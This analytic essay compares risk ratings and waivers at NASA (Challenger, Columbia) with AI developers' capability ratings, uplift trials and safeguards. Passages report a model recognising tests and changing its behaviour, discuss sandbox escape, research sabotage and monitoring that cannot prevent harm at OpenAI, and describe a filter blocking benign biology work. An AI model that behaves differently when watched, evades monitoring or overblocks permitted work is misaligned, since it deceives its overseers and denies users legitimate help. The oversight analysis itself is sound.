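The correct rating changed little because many managers didn't believe it. Glynn Lunney, who ran the Shuttle programme in 1983, thought the second ring would work except when small errors in the dimensions of the parts added up. Neither the new entry nor the waiver mentioned that view. Most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall kept listing the joint as 1R, and Marshall's tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

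### One manager imposes a launch constraint and waives it six times

Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. From early 1984, more than half of flights damaged a field joint. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. NASA accepted that margin of about 5% as a reason to fly.

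A flight in April 1985 contradicted the prediction. In one nozzle joint, at the rear of the booster, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, and the gas then eroded the second ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

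Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He argued that the old leak test had used too little pressure to expose a bad seal, and that doubling the pressure would expose one. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which gave hot gas a path to them. After Thiokol and NASA raised the pressure for the nozzle joints, 88% of flights showed damage there.

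The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, which was in the less critical category, 1R. The field joint, which failed on Challenger, was in category 1 and had no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to Mulloy that if the erosion calculation had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers in Houston, but it did not. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official at the top of the launch decision chain, knew of the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system while engineers were still looking for a repair. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had refused the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed five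 days before Challenger's launch. Challenger flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier flight. The joint temperature at launch would be 31°F. Mulloy and other Marshall managers challenged the data, and Thiokol's management overruled its engineers. The Rogers Commission concluded that the company did so "to accommodate a major customer".

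The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern. Once the commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was plain. Field joints had suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

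7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 0.3%.

Challenger shows that in a system of risk levels, the power to grant exceptions matters as much as the power to assign levels. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to launch, and he could lift the constraint without telling anyone who might have objected. Sending the exception to someone more senior would not have been enough. The 1983 waiver did reach headquarters, where Weeks signed it believing that the booster was "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Whoever grants an exception needs to understand the hazard and be independent of the schedule.

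A waiver that expires helps only if renewing it requires new evidence that the hazard has shrunk. Mulloy's waivers each lasted for one flight, so he had to reconsider the problem six times, and he reached the same answer each time.

### Foam loss becomes a maintenance matter

NASA originally required that the critical zone of the Shuttle's external tank shed no debris. Engineers designed the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles on that assumption, and parts of the heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how managers came to treat such damage as routine repair work between flights.

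Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near one of the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. When NASA noticed that foam had come off this ramp, it normally declared an In-Flight Anomaly. Before the next launch, a named part of the agency then had to solve the problem or prove that it did not endanger the vehicle or crew.

NASA became less and less rigorous about this duty. After the first known bipod loss, in 1983, it closed the anomaly by repairing the orbiter, and the closing documents mentioned no correction to the foam. In 1992 two offices closed the same event on incompatible grounds. One called foam loss an "accepted risk", a label for a threat that NASA understood, could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. The other said it was not a safety issue, which meant there was no threat to accept. By 1993 managers were closing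 anomalies because the foam loss was "in-family", or within past experience, a test that made a fault easier to accept the more often it happened.

An earlier flight had come close to disaster in 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the skin beneath to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander told the board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

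### The October 2002 foam loss gets an "action"

On 7 October 2002 a piece of bipod foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke away during the launch of Atlantis and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA had declared an In-Flight Anomaly for every earlier bipod foam loss it had noticed, and its photo analysts recommended declaring one again. A control board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle programme manager, decided against it and instead assigned an "action", asking the tank's managers to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December. The next shuttle was due to launch before then, on 10 November, and NASA later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well.

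The more serious label would have threatened the schedule. NASA did not know what caused the foam loss, so it could not have fixed the problem quickly, and nobody had done the engineering analysis needed to prove the foam loss harmless. If the November mission had slipped beyond early December, the crew waiting on the International Space Station would have exceeded its 180-day limit. NASA would also have missed its 19 February 2004 launch date for Node 2, a section of the station. Meeting that date required ten launches in less than 16 months, and the agency had staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on doing so. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

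It is less certain that an anomaly label would have stopped the flights. After heavy foam loss in 1997, NASA flew nine more missions with an anomaly open while it tried out repairs. Managers could have used the stricter label in 2002 and still found grounds to launch. But the label would have forced a discussion at Columbia's pre-launch review. Programme rules did not require one for the action that managers assigned instead, and the review documents do not mention the October foam loss.

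Managers discussed the foam before the November mission. The tank project's case for flying relied on past safe landings and on a false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding another loss of bipod foam at 99%. The board later found that bipod foam had come off on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10%. The reviewers rejected the claim that foam was not a safety issue and classified it as an "accepted risk". Foam loss did not meet NASA's own definition of that term, because nobody fully understood the problem and it kept recurring.

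Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003. This time engineers first gave the strike a suitably serious rating, "out-of-family", which called for a "Tiger Team" with defined powers and responsibilities. NASA never gave that status to the group that assessed the strike. The group's engineers estimated the damage with a model tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, although this piece measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Managers declined to seek pictures of the wing, and Columbia broke up during re-entry.

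The October decision shows why, in a system of risk levels, the deadline on an exception should depend on when people will next be exposed to the hazard. A December deadline was of no use to a crew launching in November. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it gave itself 60 days to investigate a doubtful rating but released the model after 30.

### Did managers see the danger?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the decision to launch Challenger. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*, describes it as the process by which departures from safety norms become ingrained in an organisation. On Vaughan's account, NASA's managers accepted a little damage, saw the shuttle return, and judged the next flight by that one, without ever deciding to gamble. In *System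 Effects*, Vaughan argues that each decision made sense to the people who made it, partly because every mission had anomalies and one more did not stand out.

Vaughan had begun by looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls examining the three most controversial apparent violations of NASA's rules and finding that all three actions complied with the rules. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, explains that she also blamed "structural secrecy", her term for the way information got lost between layers of the agency.

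The rival account is that managers recognised the danger and traded safety for the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports that the Rogers Commission concluded managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Only "had known" supports the rival account, because a manager who should have known may have sincerely misjudged the danger.

For most of Challenger's history, Vaughan's account fits better. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall described every case of O-ring erosion to headquarters and still concluded that it was safe to fly, which people hiding a known danger would be unlikely to do. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had warned in July of a catastrophe, told the commission that test results had made him comfortable with flying within the range of past experience. Her account explains the eve of the launch less well. Thiokol's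 engineers had pointed out that no flight had launched with joints anywhere near 31°F, so there was no precedent to rely on. During the company's private discussion, a senior executive asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat".

The October 2002 decision also suggests that schedule pressure played a part. If managers had merely grown used to foam loss, they could have declared an anomaly, as before, and closed it with a weak justification. Instead, they changed the label at a time when a delay mattered more than usual. The Columbia board found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" such decisions. Linda Ham, who attended the October meetings and led the management team during Columbia's flight, wrote while the shuttle was in orbit that the earlier case for flying "was lousy then and still is". She seems to have thought the argument was poor without thinking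 the foam was dangerous, since the board found that she was mostly asking what the foam meant for the next launch.

In a chapter called *History As Cause*, the board used Vaughan's phrase for both accidents. This adds little independent support, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter. Others have since used the term more loosely. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide for chemical engineers, applies it to limits that people have "consciously violated", which is close to the account Vaughan rejected.

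Both accounts support taking the power to grant waivers away from the managers who run the schedule. An independent reviewer can stop a manager who is tempted to gamble, and can notice a hazard that a manager no longer sees. *Organizational Structure* reproduces the Columbia board's call for an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers. NASA lacked such a check in 1986. Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer had one person spending a quarter of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spending a tenth.

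### How much a safe return proves

Before Challenger's last flight, 24 shuttles had launched and returned. Suppose each flight had carried a 3% chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

0.97²⁴ = 48%.

With a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of that record would have been 98%. The record was therefore weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe, because a design 30 times safer would have been only about twice as likely to produce it.

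The foam record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The case for flying in November 2002 included 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam, but only flights that shed a large piece tested whether the orbiter could survive one. The board identified six losses of bipod foam before Columbia's last flight. If one such loss in ten were fatal, the chance of surviving all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

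Safe flights can also produce evidence of danger. When an O-ring eroded by nearly twice the predicted maximum, it showed that the prediction was wrong, even though the crew came home. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", because NASA treated each safe flight as a reason to lower the standard for the next one.

NASA had a better method available. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the risk from the orbiter's tiles by tracing the chain of events from a lost tile to a burn-through to the failure of a vital system. They put the chance of losing an orbiter this way at about one in 1,000 per flight, attributed about 40% of that risk to debris, and found that 15% of the tile area accounted for about 85% of it. NASA praised the study but, in the board's view, did not make full use of it. However,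 the estimate covered only the tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing.

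## Anthropic's biology ratings: choosing a level when tests cannot settle it

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. NASA's managers, facing a similar doubt, chose the less cautious option and kept flying the Shuttle although nobody had proved that foam loss was harmless.

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if, compared with the tools available in 2023, it significantly helped people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for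 every earlier model. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not certain that Opus 4 posed a severe bioweapon risk but could not rule it out, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

Acting early also let Anthropic refine the ASL-3 protections before anyone's safety clearly depended on them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun to prepare ASL-3 before it finished testing Opus 4, because it expected a model to need the standard soon. The protections included more than 100 security controls, one of which limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. The weights are a very large file, so a slow transfer gives staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

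### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests, which cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold. Showing that requires harder tests, usually with human volunteers.

Anthropic did run one such study, an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans on the key steps.

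The control group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score to get the uplift. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
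| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
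| Questioning by Deloitte's experts | No fixed bar | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to matter |

Opus 4's uplift was inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, so on its face the trial supported the lower level. Anthropic judged the result too close to count as ruling the threshold out. The small groups justify some of that caution. Each of the two averages behind the figure came with a margin of 13 points. If both were wrong by the full margin in the dangerous direction, the uplift would be

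(63 + 13) ÷ (25 − 13) = 6.3,

and if both were wrong in the safe direction it would be

(63 − 13) ÷ (25 + 13) = 1.3.

These are extremes, and the true value was probably much nearer 2.5, but so small a trial could not exclude a value above 2.8.

Other features of the trial suggested less danger. Every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic considered a written plan a much weaker guide than real work with real materials. The scale was also faulty, because when the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score gives an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached the danger line of 5. *Claude 4 You*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem and quoted a reply that the metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

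Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level, ASL-2. Both of the model's virology scores fell between the two bars, where Anthropic's method called for more evaluation. The company concluded from the other evidence, including the trial and the experts' opinion, that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. That was reasonable, but another rater could have concluded that the same scores did not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

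This evidence was thin, but other developers had published even less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, out of seven companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### An invented trial with an uncertain result

In this hypothetical example, a developer's policy puts a model in the higher risk level if it raises the share of novices who complete a difficult task by at least 25 percentage points. The developer recruits 80 novices and gives half of them the model. Of the 40 with the model, 20 succeed (50%), compared with 12 of the 40 without it (30%). The best estimate of the uplift is therefore 20 points, which is 5 points below the threshold.

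Another 80 novices would have produced a somewhat different figure. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.107, or 10.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 41 points, or 1.96 standard errors either way, so the trial is compatible with a model that is useless to novices and with one far above the threshold.

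The interval extends both above and below 25, so the test doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. A developer that requires proof of crossing will therefore choose the lower level, while one that requires proof that the model has not crossed will choose the higher level. A developer that follows the best estimate will choose the lower level, but two more successes in the assisted group would have led it to choose the higher one.

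More data could settle the matter, but if the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 700 people in each group before the interval fell wholly below 25. If the best estimate were only half as far from the threshold, it would need about four times as many. Models close to a threshold, whose level is in doubt, therefore need the most people to test.

The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to run a good test. A developer that may assume its model is safe until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to run a large trial, because a small one will rarely prove anything. If it must prove safety instead, a small trial will usually leave it paying for safeguards that a better trial might show are unnecessary. Under-rating a model usually does far more damage than over-rating it, so there is a strong case for requiring developers to prove safety. OpenAI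 also followed this rule when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

That rule also has a weakness. As models improve, fewer tests can rule out dangerous capabilities, so a developer may place every new model in the higher level. The level would then no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Why tests misplace a model

A confidence interval allows only for chance. Many other errors push a score in one direction, and a larger sample would not remove them.

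The method used to draw answers from a model can nearly double its score. On questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it averaged 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic used the lower figure because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. An attacker who could check the answers would get more out of the same model.

Missing tools have a similar effect. On a public set of laboratory questions, Anthropic's threshold was human-level performance in all four categories. Opus 4 reached it in three and fell well short in the fourth, reading scientific figures. But Anthropic had run the test without giving the model search or bioinformatics software.

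Tools also improve after a developer has assigned the level. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams reported serious operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). If Anthropic fixed those problems, the model would become more useful to a weapon maker without any retraining.

Some tests have become too easy to be useful. Experts average 22.1% on the virology questions with images, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten them. When models on both sides of a threshold pass a test, the test can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it. Anthropic stopped using a programming test as a rule-out test for the same reason, after Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above the 20% bar.

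A score can also be too high because the answers are already published. Anthropic found that models could do well on some computational biology tasks by looking up the results, although the tasks were meant to measure original analysis. Scores also vary between human graders. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons knowledge questions, but Anthropic thought the grading was too unreliable for the difference to mean much.

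Anthropic could not say what score on the creative biology questions would be dangerous, so it compared Opus 4 with the previous model and found little change. Such a comparison can miss a threshold if each model is only slightly better than the last. Anthropic recognised this and gave the result little weight. NASA was less cautious with a similar comparison when it accepted foam loss because it was within past experience.

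Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal states indicated that in 43% of transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5, a few months older, was 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. The audit concerned general conduct, and the figures do not show that any biology score was wrong. But if a model performs worse or behaves better when it detects a test, its developer will tend to rate its risk too low.

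### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's 2025 tests did not settle whether a model that helps people with written tasks also helps them do the laboratory work. Experts told the company that "tacit knowledge", the practical skill gained by doing laboratory work, is an important barrier to making weapons, though some thought others overstated its importance.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Language models were already outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Those tests don't measure manual skill, or whether a novice can get a good answer out of a model and apply it over a long and complicated project. The researchers therefore randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without mid-2025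 AI models, in the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They registered the design in advance, had independent judges assess the outcomes, and fixed their statistical analysis before they learned who had received which kind of help.

The help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is the best evidence that Anthropic rated Opus 4 too high. The ASL-3 threshold was about helping people with basic training, and Hong and colleagues measured what such people achieved. Anthropic's own trial had measured written plans, in groups of ten or fewer, and Anthropic had to estimate how an advantage in planning would carry over to the real world. If a model makes written plans two and a half times better but does little for laboratory work, the trial overstated the danger. In that case, Anthropic and its users spent months burdened by protections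 that the models of the time did not warrant.

On the other side, a non-significant result from a trial of about this size can rule out a very large effect, but the trial can easily miss a moderate one when few people succeed. Suppose there are two groups of 76, and 8 people in the unassisted group finish. If 16 finish in the assisted group, the model has doubled the success rate, but the difference still falls short of the usual standard of significance, which would take 17.

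The trial also measured typical novices, whereas the danger comes from the rare person who is unusually determined and has more time. A model might help that person a great deal without changing the average. But making a weapon takes many more steps than the trial's core tasks, and any of them could stop a novice, so the trial may also have made the whole project look easier than it is.

Anthropic chose the level in May 2025, before Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. A rating can be sensible given what the rater knew at the time and still turn out to be higher than necessary.

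On balance, the trial should lower estimates of how much mid-2025 models could help a novice. It does not show that the precautionary rating was a mistake, because strong safeguards can be worth having even when they are probably unnecessary. It provides little evidence about late-2026 models, which are much more capable.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required proof of safety and committed the company to pausing if safeguards were not ready. This caused little difficulty at ASL-3, because the company had the required safeguards in place. The safeguards for higher levels were not ready, so a series of inconclusive tests could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued.

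The revised policy dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that testing often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports.

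A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, another LessWrong post, suspected that Anthropic had weakened its policy partly because it no longer expected to be able to prove a leading model safe. Another commenter replied that the passage quoted as evidence, in which Anthropic called for faster progress on safeguards, did not imply this. Anthropic has similarly acknowledged that its tests are inconclusive, though that does not mean it has given up on them.

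The more serious objection is that the promise was meant to bind Anthropic when a pause would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. Abandoning a promise under competitive pressure also gives rivals less reason to make or keep their own. Anthropic's defenders can answer that pausing alone might have achieved little except to remove one of the more cautious developers from the frontier. The strength of that answer depends on whether others would have followed Anthropic's example, which nobody has tested.

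### The biology ratings of 2026

Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. All of its leading models reach CB-1, so the dispute is now about whether they reach CB-2.

Anthropic (2026) concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it added protections against novel weapons too. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that developers make many real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels, defined by which obstacles to weapon-making a model removes. These would make each step in a developer's duties smaller, but would also give raters more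 boundaries to argue over.

In September Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 and judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that much of that evidence came from labour-intensive studies with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human studies resemble the real danger more closely, but a company that releases a model every few weeks has little time to run them.

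Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic gave teams of scientists 16 hours to work on demanding research problems with the model. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants who worked on it, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

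The model produced reports quickly, but none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It often overestimated how new an idea was or cited research that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have pushed the model over the threshold. But he doubted the method, because Anthropic had not made clear what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and he described its ratings as "ultimately a function of vibes". He argued that a model or its users will at some point overcome the failures of judgement that now hold the work back, and he was not convinced that such tests would detect the change in advance. The results partly support him. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, and the conclusion that the model was still safe rested mainly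 on poor feasibility scores, which would give little warning of a sudden improvement in the quality of the ideas.

The safeguards also hindered people with no interest in weapons. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity protections and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking the first version of Fable to plan the translation of his software for measuring gene activity into another programming language. The system blocked the request at once and offered him a less capable model.

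One researcher's bad experience proves little, but Anthropic acknowledged a wider problem. In August it changed the filters so that biology questions triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It did so without lowering the model's risk level. Much of the disruption that seemed to come from a cautious rating therefore came from badly aimed safeguards, and a developer can often reduce such disruption without risking a rating that is too low.

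### Staff judgement and the pace of AI research

Anthropic has found it harder still to test whether a model can automate AI research, and has relied heavily on its own employees' opinions. In 2025 it had to judge whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. All the researchers it surveyed said Opus 4 could not, and most of the test results supported that view.

Opinions were far less uniform when Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the figures. Employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. At least one person gave the top figure, and without that answer the average would fall to

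(16 × 152 − 700) ÷ 15 = 115%.

Staff are well placed to judge the model because they use it every day on the work in question. But they may misjudge their own speed, and their employer has an interest in the answer. Even accurate estimates would not show how fast the company as a whole was advancing, since some parts of research may hold up the rest. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had chosen the right level for the model but that its process was "breaking down".

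METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that this model posed little risk of runaway research. It found no fault with how the company had presented its evidence, but objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it replaced researchers altogether. Anthropic's reworded threshold of July 2026 addresses this objection by including a test of whether the pace of progress has doubled.

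Uncertainty remained even with a numerical threshold. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

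METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

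As in the invented trial, the plausible range spans the threshold. Anthropic treated such doubt about Opus 4 in 2025 as a reason to apply the higher level, but this time it treated the threshold as not yet crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The finding of low risk is Anthropic's best defence, since a late rating does less harm while the danger is still small. But the threshold was meant as an early warning, which is most useful before the risk becomes high.

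Anthropic again declined to apply the threshold when it released Mythos 5.2, a few days after METR published its assessment. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology rating, objected to this decision. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that week, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

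## GPT-5.3-Codex: an agreed level, a dispute over what it required

OpenAI and its critics agreed on the risk level of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, but disagreed about what that level required. Anthropic and its reviewers, by contrast, disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within a week, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that the level required.

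### Why OpenAI chose High

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, reports that the company studied past incidents in which hackers had caused severe harm in these ways. Each incident had required skill at finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. OpenAI used a separate test for each skill.

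| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, professional level | Break into practice targets (finding flaws) | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit real flaws in web applications (consistency) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network (whole attacks) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests, though some margins were thin. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the new model gained three points. It made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gain was about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The gain on the simulated networks was much larger, but a model only had to succeed once in 16 tries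 to pass a scenario there.

OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model and found that it solved none of the challenges in another benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It applied the level because it could not rule High out, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

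### The Midas Project's complaint

Some of the duties that come with a High risk level are about criminals who might misuse the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, used two other models to screen conversations, and required people who often used its riskier hacking abilities to verify their identity. Nobody disputed that the High level required these measures.

OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, where a model works against its developer's intentions, when the company uses a High model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model that could hack well might break out of its isolated environment or sabotage research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken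 its own commitments and therefore SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers to follow the safety policies they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

OpenAI's own account supports part of the charge. The company had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before the model carried them out. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. The remaining dispute was over whether OpenAI was required to have anything better.

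### Two readings of one clause

The Preparedness Framework has a table with separate columns for each level's capability threshold, risk and safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column lists "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use, without any condition. The condition is in the risk column, where OpenAI wrote that, in conjunction with a "Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get past its sandboxing or monitoring might undermine its control of every other risk.

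The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together. In the system card, it wrote that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability came with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in future versions.

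OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet the condition. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process without showing long-range autonomy. The company relied on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It wrote in the system card that it had no evidence the model was inclined to escape or sabotage research, and that its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment.

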